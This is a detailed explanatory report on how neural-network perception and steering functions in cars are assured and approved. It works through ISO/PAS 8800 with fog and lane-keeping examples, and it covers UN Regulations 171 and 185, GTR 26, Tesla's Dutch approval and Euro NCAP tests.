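The developer next translates the requirements into a form that machine-learning engineers can test. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. The detector must score at least 0.90. The developer has to justify that this threshold satisfies all three requirements. A score of 0.90 doesn't guarantee this, because a detector that finds 90% of the signs and never reports a false one scores about 0.90 but fails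 the 95% requirement.

A separate robustness requirement demands the same score across stated ranges:

- four levels each of rain and fog
- glare from three angles, or none
- three levels of ambient light
- up to 50% of the sign hidden
- up to severe damage to the sign

The data requirements concern relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For instance, images must be representative of those from the car's own camera, and labelling staff must draw each box around the whole sign, even if it is partly hidden. Completeness is the most demanding requirement, because the data must represent every viable combination of conditions. The listed levels give 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 classes of sign, and Hawkins's data set has about 52,000 images. Some combinations are impossible, but many of the others almost certainly have few or no images. The team finds too few images with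 heavy rain and adds synthetic images, using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain.

The images come from Germany, although the car will drive in Britain. The team deletes signs that don't exist on British roads, but the images still lack British signs that don't exist in Germany. The team also accepts images from a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance.

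The team starts from a network used in an autonomous truck, trains many candidate models from it and keeps those that meet the requirements on test images. It then picks the model with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections, and records why. Reusing the truck's network saves computing time, but Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that further training changes a model's parameters and so invalidates earlier safety proofs.

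People who took no part in development assemble the verification data and add difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins's stated aim is for the detector to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver, and checking that requires results for human drivers as well as a haze curve.

A haze level of 0.5 also does not specify a visibility distance. In a common model of real fog, the share of light that arrives from an object at distance d is e^(−3d/V), where V is the visibility. If 0.5 means that software replaces half of each pixel's brightness with fog grey, it corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, which is light fog. At a visibility of 100 metres, only 9% of the sign's light arrives, which corresponds to a haze level of about 0.9, far above the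 tested limit.

Hawkins says a real project would go through these steps repeatedly. If the detector does not work well enough in fog, one remedy is to renegotiate with the vehicle team and allow the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

### The same steps for a lane-keeping network

Take a Level 2 lane-keeping function for motorways, with invented numbers. The vehicle-level requirement is that the system does not steer the car out of its lane. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane of 3.5 metres, has 0.8 metres on each side. The vehicle team reserves half of this for crosswind, the steering controller and a car that is already off-centre. The network gets the other 0.4 metres:

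*At up to 130 km/h, in bends of at least 500 metres' radius and with visibility of at least 150 metres, the path 1.5 seconds ahead shall lie within 0.4 metres of the lane centre in 99.9% of frames. No larger error shall last longer than 0.3 seconds.*

The last sentence closes the loophole in the stop-sign requirement, because a network that is wrong for one long stretch of road now fails even if its overall percentage is good. The limits apply over the whole input space, which the team describes in units that someone can measure on a road: metres of visibility, degrees of sun height, the contrast of the markings. That leads to these data requirements:

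- The images come from the production camera behind the production windscreen.
- The lane centre comes from a survey accurate to 5 centimetres. Human driving is a poor substitute, because people cut corners and wander.
- An instrument records the visibility, so that "150 metres" is a measurement and not a label that somebody chose by eye.
- No test road appears in the training data. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a random split would put near copies on both sides.
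- Synthetic images carry a mark, so that the team can report their results separately.

To verify the network, the team runs it on fog recordings cut into ten-second stretches. Suppose 3,000 independent stretches, a little over eight hours in total, pass without a violation. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is one violation per 1,000 stretches, or 0.36 per hour of fog. If one driving hour in 100 is foggy, the bound is 0.0036 per hour overall, 36 times the 10⁻⁴ per hour allowed in the earlier low-sun example. To reach 10⁻⁴, the team would need 300 hours of varied fog without a violation, or good evidence that drivers correct more of the errors than was assumed in that example.

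The team then repeats the tests on the car's own computer, which may round numbers more coarsely than the machine that trained the network. ISO requires developers to identify such differences and evaluate their effect on safety.

Validation tests whether the car stays in its lane when the network steers. The result can differ from the verification result, as in the openpilot comparison, where the version closest to the recorded human paths steered worst in simulation. If the car wanders even though every path is within the required 0.4 metres, the requirement was wrong and the team has to go back to the vehicle-level analysis.

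Some doubt remains even if the test finds no failures, because the recorded fog may have been more uniform than a bank of fog in a valley, and the road markings may have been better than those where customers drive. The requirement also does not cover visibility below 150 metres, and a driver cannot be expected to estimate that distance reliably. The manufacturer therefore needs either a function that detects thick fog or evidence that the network's errors remain manageable in it.

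### The assurance argument and the years after sale

ISO says that the variety of applications and the pace of change rule out detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. It therefore has each project write its own assurance argument, which for a steering network becomes part of the car's safety case. The argument starts from a claim, splits it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Hawkins builds it in five fragments, and for the lane-keeping network they could look like this:

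| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The vehicle-level requirements for the network are complete and correct. | Hazard analysis, input space definition |
| An error limit of 0.4 metres satisfies them. | Lane widths, tests of the steering controller |
| The data represent the stated conditions. | Camera checks, survey accuracy, counts for each condition |
| The team chose a suitable model and trained it properly. | Development log, comparison of candidates |
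| The network meets its requirements. | Results on independent recordings, list of known weaknesses |

The draft's annex also describes assurance claim points, which are places in the argument where the developer explains why an assumption, inference or piece of evidence deserves confidence. In the lane-keeping case, one belongs next to the figure of 3,000 stretches, to explain why the team can treat the stretches as independent.

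Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, reviewed methods for making neural networks safer and concluded that most address only one weakness, so the safety argument for a complex system will often need many methods. Training on foggy images, for example, does not help a system recognise an unfamiliar roadworks layout.

After sale, the developer must keep collecting field data, evaluate new risks and re-examine the safety argument. Abbaspour and colleagues read ISO/PAS 8800 as requiring renewed approval of any modified AI system before it goes back into operation. The manufacturer gives this approval itself, separately from type approval. For the lane-keeping network, useful data include every time a driver steers against the system, with the images from just before.

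### The neighbouring documents

Four other documents overlap with ISO/PAS 8800, including UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York.

| Document | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Safety of a complete automated driving system, from design to validation. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. | Technical specification, mainly guidance |
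| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | A scheme for any industry that sorts uses of AI by task and by how well existing safety standards fit the technology | Technical report without binding requirements, so there is nothing to certify |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, with long lists of topics to address | Voluntary standard against which an independent assessor can judge a product |
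| AMLAS | A six-stage method, from scoping to deployment, with ready-made argument patterns | Free guidance, not a certification scheme |

ISO/PAS 8800 contains binding requirements, so an assessor can certify conformity with it, but the certificate does not authorize the sale of a car. The two documents on whole automated vehicles, ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600, do not cover Level 2. A manufacturer of lane-keeping assistance therefore relies mainly on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, perhaps with AMLAS as a working method.

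AMLAS, which Hawkins helped develop, has visibly influenced the BSI example, which uses the same four criteria for data. The example therefore shows well how the documents fit together, but it is weak evidence that a team without York's help would produce an equally clear argument. AMLAS concentrates on the work before release. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds that a method that, like AMLAS, supports robustness verification and offline testing does not fully address monitoring during operation.

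None of these documents is legally binding by itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, the UN working group on AI included ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and UL 4600 in its literature review of April 2026. The group's draft catalogue of 23 AI risks refers to ISO/PAS 8800 among the ways to manage them. An approval authority may therefore recognise the terms in a manufacturer's argument, but it need not accept the argument just because it follows the standard.

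### Criticism and revision

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the vehicle's acceptable risk has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component, and that this has not been done for Level 3 systems. This is the most important criticism for steering networks. The stop-sign example has the same weakness, because it starts with a permissible number of missed signs without explaining how that number was derived.

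ISO responds that hazard and risk analysis belong to the vehicle-level standards. This division is sensible, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the critics find the same gap in those standards. Somebody still has to translate a limit on deaths per hour into a limit, in centimetres, on a steering network's path error.

Ullrich and colleagues, whose survey appeared a month before ISO/PAS 8800, criticised automotive standards for lagging behind general AI standards on data and on the life cycle after release. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses much of this with a data set life cycle, in which developers analyse the data for gaps that could cause harm, and with a clause on operation. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the specification incomplete for large language models in vehicles, partly because it has only a few short sections on value alignment, the fit between a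 model's behaviour and human values. Value alignment matters little for a network that only outputs a path.

ISO has a good reason to leave out thresholds, because a limit of 0.4 metres that suits a narrow car may be dangerous for a lorry. That reason is weaker for leaving out test conditions. ISO could ask every developer to report results at the same few visibilities, in metres, without setting pass marks, so that an authority could compare two systems.

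ISO marked the 2024 document as due for revision on 10 February 2026 and proposed two successor parts the same day (ISO, 2026). It first planned these as Publicly Available Specifications but later changed them to full International Standards, which it registered as projects on 7 October. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2026) will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (ISO, 2026) will set general requirements for any technology or application, so it is unlikely to specify how much fog a steering network must handle. ISO plans to put detailed requirements for methods such as machine learning in later parts. Full standards often take about three years, so manufacturers will probably work with the 2024 text until around 2029.

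## Approval of steering assistance under a driver's supervision

ISO/PAS 8800 lets a manufacturer choose how much fog its steering network must handle. To sell a driver assistance system in Europe, the manufacturer must also get it approved by an authority, which relies mainly on two UN regulations. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment and sets separate tests for each automatic steering function. Regulation 171, in force since 22 September 2024, covers Level 2 systems as a whole, under the name driver control assistance systems (DCAS).

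### Regulation 79: one function, one test

Regulation 79 sorts automatic steering into lettered categories. Category A covers parking and other manoeuvres at walking pace. Category B1 systems keep the car in its lane while the driver holds the wheel. Category C systems change lanes at the driver's command, on divided roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation also defines B2, D and E, for longer hands-off steering and more independent lane changes, but contains no requirements for approving them.

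For B1, the manufacturer declares the highest lateral acceleration at which the system can follow a bend. Test engineers drive through a marked bend at 80 to 90% of that value with their hands off the wheel, and the car must not cross a lane marking. They then deliberately take a bend too fast, measure the force needed to override the steering, and time the hands-off warnings. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2021 proposal set a minimum sampling rate of 100 readings per second and let engineers measure the override force with a steering robot.

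Another laboratory can repeat such a test and should get the same result. But the track has clean lines and the weather is usually good, so the test mostly checks the steering controller and provides little evidence about the network that finds the lane. The approach also doesn't cover functions outside its categories, such as steering through a roundabout.

### What Regulation 171 changed

The negotiators wrote Regulation 171 to fill that gap. Its introduction, in the Official Journal of the European Union, describes technology-neutral provisions for systems that go beyond the limits of Regulation 79. The authority now combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents and safety management, track and public-road tests, and monitoring after sale.

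The requirements come in three strengths, and the wording decides what the manufacturer has to prove:

- "The system shall" means always, including in every relevant test.
- "The system shall aim to" allows for failures caused by outside disturbances or unusual circumstances.
- "The system shall be designed to" marks requirements that the authority checks mainly by examining the design, because tests cannot settle them.

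If a system fails to meet a requirement of either of the two weaker kinds during the assessment, the manufacturer must explain why and show that the system is still free from unreasonable risk. Regulation 171 uses the European Commission's comparison with a manually driven vehicle but applies it only "within the system boundaries", so a manufacturer can benefit from setting narrow boundaries.

### The steering rules

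The central requirement is that, within its boundary conditions, the system must never let the vehicle unintentionally cross a lane marking at lateral accelerations up to a maximum that the manufacturer declares. This maximum may not exceed 3 m/s² for cars and vans or 2.5 m/s² for buses and lorries.

Lateral acceleration in a bend is the speed squared divided by the radius. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) in a bend with a 500-metre radius, it is 2.6 m/s², so a system whose manufacturer declares 3 m/s² has to hold the lane there. If the manufacturer declares only 2 m/s², the system has to slow the car to about 114 km/h first, and the regulation requires it to be able to do so. A car may exceed 3 m/s² if it informs the driver visually, stays predictable and controllable, keeps to the detected speed limit, and is not warning the driver about inattention.

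A second limit concerns lateral jerk, the rate at which lateral acceleration changes. Its average over any half second may not exceed 5 m/s³, so lateral acceleration can change by at most 2.5 m/s² in that time. This prevents abrupt steering but does not make the chosen path correct.

The regulation states that the declared accelerations may not be achievable in bad weather, with different tyres or on a sloping road. This proviso makes most sense as an allowance for grip, since two of the three examples concern it. A car on ice cannot corner at 3 m/s², however well its cameras detect the lane. On wet asphalt, good tyres usually provide enough grip for this. A network that loses the lane lines in rain therefore has a perception problem, and it would be a stretch to excuse it under this proviso. The feature may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy in any of these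 conditions.

### Boundaries, and a file on fog

Annex 3, Appendix 3 lists factors a manufacturer should consider when declaring its system boundaries, including road type, road surface, the availability of lane markings, roadworks, fog and mist, precipitation, temperature, time of day and light. The list is guidance and sets no values. For example, it does not require manufacturers to support driving in fog or define the visibility at which fog begins.

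The system "shall aim to detect" its boundaries. When it detects that it has crossed one, it must stop assisting in a controllable way and notify the driver at once. The manufacturer must state which boundaries the system can detect and how. If the system cannot detect a boundary, the manufacturer must justify to the authority's satisfaction why this does not affect safe operation.

The regulation sets a stricter rule for a blocked or misaligned sensor because it treats this as a failure, which the system "shall be capable of detecting". The same grey picture can therefore fall under different standards of proof, depending on whether dirt on the lens or fog caused it.

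Here is what the documents for a camera-only motorway system might contain on fog, with invented figures:

| Requirement | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Declare the boundary | Visibility of at least 150 metres, at speeds up to 130 km/h |
| Explain how the system detects it | Software compares the contrast of lane markings near the car and farther away. Results on drives with measured visibility, including missed fog and false alarms |
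| Justify what it cannot detect | At night, fresh reflective paint can make fog look thinner than it is. Evidence that the car still keeps its lane in these cases |
| Describe behaviour beyond the boundary | Path errors at 100 and 50 metres' visibility with the system still on |
| Hand back control safely | An early message, a gradual reduction of steering torque, and a rule against switching on and off in patchy fog |
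| Inform the driver | A plain explanation of the limit in the manual and in free online material |

The second row is the hardest for a car with only cameras, because the software has to judge the fog from images that the fog has degraded. Radar would help the car keep its distance from other vehicles, but it does not detect painted lane markings.

The declared visibility boundary must also allow for braking as well as steering. At 130 km/h, a path 1.5 seconds ahead reaches 54 metres, well within a visibility of 150 metres. Stopping from that speed at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, plus 36 metres for each second of delay, so a one-second delay brings the total to 166 metres. A system could therefore steer correctly at the boundary but be unable to stop in time for a stationary car. The manufacturer would need to set a lower speed limit in fog or a boundary above 150 metres.

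### What the authority reads and what it drives

The audit in Annex 3 overlaps considerably with ISO 21448. The manufacturer's analysis must include situations in which a fault-free system is dangerous because it misunderstands its surroundings, and must describe the measures that keep the car safe when climate, dust, water or ice affects performance. It must also list every input the system senses, with its working range. The annex sets no performance criteria of its own. The authority assesses whether the manufacturer's explanation is "understandable, logical" and whether the validation plans are suitable and complete. Some of the confidential analysis stays at the manufacturer's premises, where the authority may inspect it.

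Annex 4 contains the physical tests. The basic lane-keeping test uses the method from Regulation 79, with one bend driven at 80 to 90% of the declared lateral acceleration and another at a speed that would exceed the declared value by more than 0.3 m/s². For a system declared at 3 m/s², the speed in the first test would be about 125 to 132 km/h on a bend with a 500-metre radius. Extended tests add an S-bend, different speeds and curvatures, and, where the system supports them, different lane edges, such as a single marking or an unmarked road edge. The manufacturer must also declare whether steering assistance continues when only parked cars or a kerb show where the lane runs.

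Each basic test has two runs. If one fails, the engineers repeat it once, and two good runs out of three are enough to pass. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is p²(3 − 2p). A system that succeeds in 90% of runs passes 97% of the time, and one that succeeds in 70% still passes 78% of the time. The test would be lenient by itself, but the manufacturer must also document success in at least 90% of the corresponding tests, and the authority may demand more runs. The strictness of the approval therefore depends largely on how closely the authority examines the manufacturer's results.

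These tests cover weather mostly indirectly. The track tests take place in conditions that allow the system to switch on, and no lane-keeping test specifies rain or a visibility in metres. On public roads, the authority chooses the route, time of day and environmental conditions. It must cover different light levels, as far as the system's boundaries allow, and include situations where the system approaches its limits, for example through changes in visibility. If there is no fog during the road tests, the manufacturer supplies evidence from its own validation. Simulated fog is accepted as evidence only with a credibility assessment, which examines whether the simulation can be trusted for that purpose.

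### Later amendments

Negotiators have already amended the regulation several times. The 01 series, which became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025), introduced provisions for system-initiated manoeuvres and for driving without requests to put hands on the wheel (proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171*, 2024). The UN's administrative committee adopted a 02 series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). It extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways and tightens driver monitoring.

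In January 2026, China's representative on the UN working party for automated vehicles asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* includes the answer that each series adds new uses and does not fix safety deficiencies. This is a reason to amend the text but not evidence that it works. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway's representative approved of stricter driver monitoring but feared that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring these systems too close to automated driving.

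The working party also sent a supplement to the 01 series to a vote in November 2026. The draft clarifies boundary detection and the repeatability of algorithms that do not follow fixed rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Repeatability matters for steering networks because a car that enters the same bend 10 centimetres further left gives its network a different image, and the network may steer the car along a noticeably different path. Two successful test runs are then weaker evidence that a third will succeed.

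### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW obtained approval for a hands-off motorway system under Regulation 171. Tesla also needed exemptions under Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's framework law on type approval. Article 39 covers new technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla's submission for Full Self-Driving Supervised covered these exemptions and over 400 compliance requirements under Regulation 171. Ford's hands-off BlueCruise system had already used the Article 39 route.

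In June 2026, two RDW officials explained why an end-to-end network may need this route, without naming Tesla (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026, *ADAS L2 developments*). They said that engineers sometimes cannot hold such a network to specific limits and that traditional tests have repeatability problems. The manufacturer must state why its technology conflicts with the rules, describe measures that are at least as safe as the requirements it wants to be exempt from, and present test results that prove it. RDW then checks the evidence with simulation, track tests and public-road drives.

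Extending the approval beyond the Netherlands requires both a vote by the member states and authorisation by the European Commission. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, is assessing the system, paying particular attention to Finnish conditions. This focus is sensible because the network relies on camera images of the road.

RDW says it tested Tesla's FSD Supervised for more than 3,000 hours, in busy cities, on many types of road and in extreme weather. It also compared European driving data from cars with the system against data from recent Teslas without it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW does not name the measures it compared, break down the testing by weather or list the exemptions. The European Transport Safety Council sent RDW questions six days after the approval (ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026)).

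Even if there had been no injury crashes in the 1.8 million kilometres of European data, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the injury crash rate at one per 600,000 kilometres. The rate in German traffic is roughly one per 2.5 million kilometres. The comparison must therefore have rested largely on more frequent events, such as hard braking or driver takeovers, and its value depends on how well those events predict crashes.

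In April, RDW publicly called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. By June, RDW was calling it "at least as safe", for the same reason. Neither statement is a finding that the network perceives the road better than competing systems do.

### Euro NCAP's lane tests

Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that rates new cars with up to five stars, also tests lane support. Its ratings have no legal force, but manufacturers design for them. The tests mainly cover systems that correct a car drifting out of its lane, rather than systems that steer continuously.

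In the Euro NCAP protocol used until 2025, a test car travelled at 72 km/h and drifted sideways at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second towards a solid line, a dashed line or an unmarked road edge. In the basic lane-keeping runs, it could go at most 0.3 metres over the line. Other runs added an oncoming or overtaking vehicle. Euro NCAP kept the weather as uniform as it could, testing on a dry road with visibility above a kilometre, at least 2,000 lux of daylight and no driving into direct sun. This made results comparable between cars, but it excluded low sun on a wet road, the hardest conditions for a camera.

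The rating scheme introduced in 2026 puts more weight on robustness and includes variations on the standard runs. This is an improvement, but a manufacturer citing a good rating in a safety case would still have to show which variations its car was tested on, because a few runs in altered light would not establish performance in fog.

Euro NCAP's separate grading of assisted driving takes the driver into account more directly, by scoring both how well the car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged. The lower score limits the result. In 2020 the Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance and 36 for engagement, so only the 36 counted towards its result.

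### Does the driver make up for weak perception?

Regulation 171 accepts imperfect perception because a responsible driver is supervising. This reasoning is strongest for mistakes that the network makes but a person rarely would. For example, the software may mistake a seam of tar for a lane line, but few attentive drivers would do so in daylight. The driver feels the wheel turn and can override it with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about what it takes to lift five kilograms. If software errors are rare and drivers miss few of them, uncorrected errors are very rare.

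A crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 shows that a supervising driver can correct steering errors but may also fail to. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot, the company's earlier assistance system, steered out of its lane and into a barrier at a motorway exit, killing the driver. The car had veered towards the same place on earlier trips, and he had corrected it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone before the crash, and that the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds.

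One difficulty is that the driver may not have time to correct a steering error. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the car has 0.8 metres on either side. If a fault makes its lateral acceleration rise at the permitted jerk of 5 m/s³ and then hold at 3 m/s², the car reaches the line in about one second. Most errors develop more slowly. But under the original text of Regulation 171, the system may wait until the driver has looked away for five seconds before it gives the first warning. It must escalate the warning within three more seconds, demand that the driver take over within another five, and begin bringing the car to a safe stop no later than 18 seconds after the driver looked away. At 130 km/h, the car travels 180 metres in the first five seconds.

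These warnings also depend on what a camera can see of the driver. Regulation 171 acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly detect whether a driver's mind has wandered. It also warns that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less closely. If cutting steering errors tenfold led drivers to miss ten times as large a share of them, the number of uncorrected errors would stay the same.

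Crash statistics so far give the argument little support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that it had found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its studies covered older BMW and Nissan systems, some with much weaker monitoring than a new European car has. They therefore do not show whether current designs prevent crashes, but they are a reason to measure any benefit rather than assume it.

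Fog and glare are the worst case for supervision, as the low-sun example showed, and US regulators are investigating crashes of the American version of Tesla's system in such conditions. A manufacturer that relies on the driver there needs to know what share of steering errors drivers catch in poor visibility. It could put volunteers in a driving simulator, let the car drift without warning in fog, and count how many correct it before the car crosses the lane line. If all 60 volunteers did so, the 95% upper bound on the share of missed errors would still be 5%. Supporting the one in a hundred assumed in the earlier low-sun calculation would take about 300 volunteers with no misses, and they would need enough practice with the system to have started trusting it. Regulation 171 requires the authority to check some scenarios in which the driver must cope at the system's boundaries, but it sets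 no such number.

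## Approval of vehicles that drive themselves

When nobody in a vehicle is watching the road, its manufacturer cannot rely on a driver to correct the steering. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set approval rules for such vehicles since 2022. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, such as robotaxis; vehicles that shuttle between two fixed hubs; and automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own space in a car park. In June 2026, UN negotiators voted for broader rules that cover every system from Level 3 upwards.

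### What the European rules ask of a camera

Regulation 171 requires a driver assistance system only to aim to detect its boundaries. Under Regulation 2022/1426, an automated driving system (ADS) must recognise them, respond when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate leaving its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission lists the conditions: rain and snow, time of day, light, fog and mist, road and lane markings, category of road and, where it applies, geographical area. A clock and a map are enough to determine some of these, but a vehicle that relies on cameras has to judge the rest from the same images it uses to steer.

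The manufacturer sets the limits of the ODD. One operator's shuttle might run in visibility down to 200 metres and another's down to 80, and the regulation allows both if each ADS can detect when it has reached its limit. The ADS must then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place and aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². Stopping from 80 km/h at that rate takes 5.6 seconds and 62 metres. If a fog bank arrives faster than the ADS predicted, the steering network has to keep the vehicle on a sensible path over that distance in fog thicker than the ODD allows. The manufacturer therefore also needs evidence of how the network steers in conditions beyond the declared limit.

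The regulation sorts scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Its definition of critical scenarios includes heavy rain and low sun that dazzles a camera, alongside "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". But low sun is common. Vehicles heading west face it on every clear evening, and a robotaxi that treated it as an emergency would have to stop each time. A manufacturer would do better to show that its vehicle handles ordinary glare in normal operation, and to keep the critical category for rarer combinations, such as glare on a wet road with worn paint.

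Annex III of the regulation sets out the authority's tests. The lane-keeping test lasts at least five minutes. Engineers run the tests in different environmental conditions, and the manufacturer must show that the vehicle stays under safe control in untested conditions within the ODD.

A five-minute run can reveal a gross defect but little else. By the rule of three, five minutes without a lane departure gives a 95% upper bound of 36 departures per hour. Twenty such runs in different conditions total 100 minutes and lower the bound to 1.8 per hour. In the earlier low-sun example, the tolerable rate without a supervising driver was one wrong steering movement in a million hours. The manufacturer's own evidence has to cover nearly all of the gap between these two rates.

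Annex III, Part 3, point 7 comes closest to a robustness requirement. It requires perception to have "adequate robustness" against sensor malfunctions and adverse conditions but gives no metric. If a network's path error grows from 0.2 metres in dry weather to 0.35 metres in heavy rain, an assessor could focus on the near doubling of the error, or could pass the network because the error is still within the 0.4 metres that the lane width allows. The second approach is better because it ties the error to a departure from the lane, but point 7 does not require it.

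Much therefore depends on the assessors, who must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Competence in these standards does not prepare an assessor to examine a neural network's data set, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, was not published until two years after the regulation. The application form has a separate heading for the uncertainty of the results, which helps a careful assessor. A manufacturer that reports "no lane departures in fog" could state there how many hours it drove in fog.

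The Commission has also issued guidance to help national authorities apply the regulation more consistently. It published a first interpretation document in 2024 and an addendum on safety management and remote operation in early 2025. It then added guidance on the authorities' own tests and on the operational design domain (European Commission, 2025).

The EU still approves robotaxis and shuttles only in small series, with no more than 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. In March 2026, the European Commission made unlimited numbers possible, but only for valet parking.

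### Regulation 157, the forerunner

Regulation 2022/1426 leaves out vehicles that hand control back to a driver, because the EU covers those through UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping. Regulation 157 entered into force in January 2021 and was the first UN rule to let a driver stop supervising. It first applied to motorway-type roads and speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The term "lane keeping" can mislead even specialists, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) groups the regulation with driver-assistance rules, although it covers Level 3.

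Its lane-keeping test also lasts at least five minutes. The car must stay in its lane behind a car and behind a motorcycle, when the lead vehicle swerves within the lane, and when another vehicle drives close alongside. These conditions are sensible because a system that takes its path from the vehicle ahead will copy the swerve, and one that keeps too much distance from the vehicle alongside will cross the line on the other side. But none of them tests what happens when the camera cannot detect the lane markings.

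### Two agreements, two nearly identical texts

Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) on automated driving systems, together with a matching UN Regulation, on 24 June 2026. The matching text is UN Regulation 185. The forum needed two documents because it works under two treaties.

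Under the 1958 Agreement, countries such as the EU members, Britain and Japan accept one another's type approvals. The 1998 Agreement does not involve recognising approvals, so it also suits countries with self-certification, such as the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, a global technical regulation is established once the forum votes for it. Each party is then expected to begin incorporating all or part of it into national law, and one that cannot must explain why in writing. Each country decides how much to adopt through its own rulemaking.

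Australia is an exception to this division. It belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals, as its representative reminded the negotiators. The texts also number the same provisions differently, so anyone citing a paragraph needs to check which text it comes from. For example, a paragraph of the safety case requirements is 7.3.1.3 in Regulation 185 and 5.3.1.3 in GTR 26, according to WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the vehicle research group at the University of Warwick.

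Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. It will not bind countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force was expected about a month after the vote, but the six-month objection period rules this out for Regulation 185.

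The accompanying guidance will probably still be a draft at that point, so the first applicants may not have a final version for some weeks. Drafters dealt with nearly 60 change requests at a single meeting in July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What the manufacturer submits

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The manufacturer must supply four kinds of evidence, which the authority examines together, whereas approval under Regulation 79 centres on a bend test.

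The first is a safety management system, which the authority audits. It consists of the company's procedures for finding and controlling risk, from development to the years after sale. For a steering network, an auditor might ask who may release a retrained version, who reads a customer's report of a swerve, and how quickly images from that swerve reach the people who choose the training data.

The manufacturer's tests come next and must include virtual, track and real-world testing. Each test environment must be credible for its purpose. A late change to GTR 26 requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If a simulator shows falling rain but no film of water on the asphalt, the manufacturer should document the omission, because reflections from the water mislead the steering.

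The safety case connects these results to the claim that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. Sidley calls it the "center of gravity" of the GTR and notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests before they accept its claims. For the lane-keeping network described earlier, the claim "the path error stays below 0.4 metres in visibility of at least 150 metres" would be a small part of the safety case. The case also has to explain what happens when a camera fails, a lorry hides the markings or the network is wrong.

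The manufacturer must also plan how it will monitor the vehicles after sale and report problems. GTR 26 requires images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a recorded event, which should show investigators roughly what the road looked like when the steering went wrong.

Suppliers would like to do some of this work once for many vehicles. Britain has raised the possibility of approving an ADS as a separate technical unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. This would spare suppliers repeated audits. However, a camera-based ADS is harder to approve separately from its vehicle than a tyre, because the height of the camera, the slope of the windscreen and the response of the steering motor all affect where the car goes. The British paper therefore proposes shared requirements for safety management but keeps validation in the vehicle.

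### Coverage as a legal requirement

Regulation 185 makes coverage, or how completely a set of tests represents the conditions of use, part of the approval. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main clauses. The safety case must set out the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The authority checks whether the virtual, track and real-world results together provide enough coverage for the manufacturer's claims. Tests must include situations at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD.

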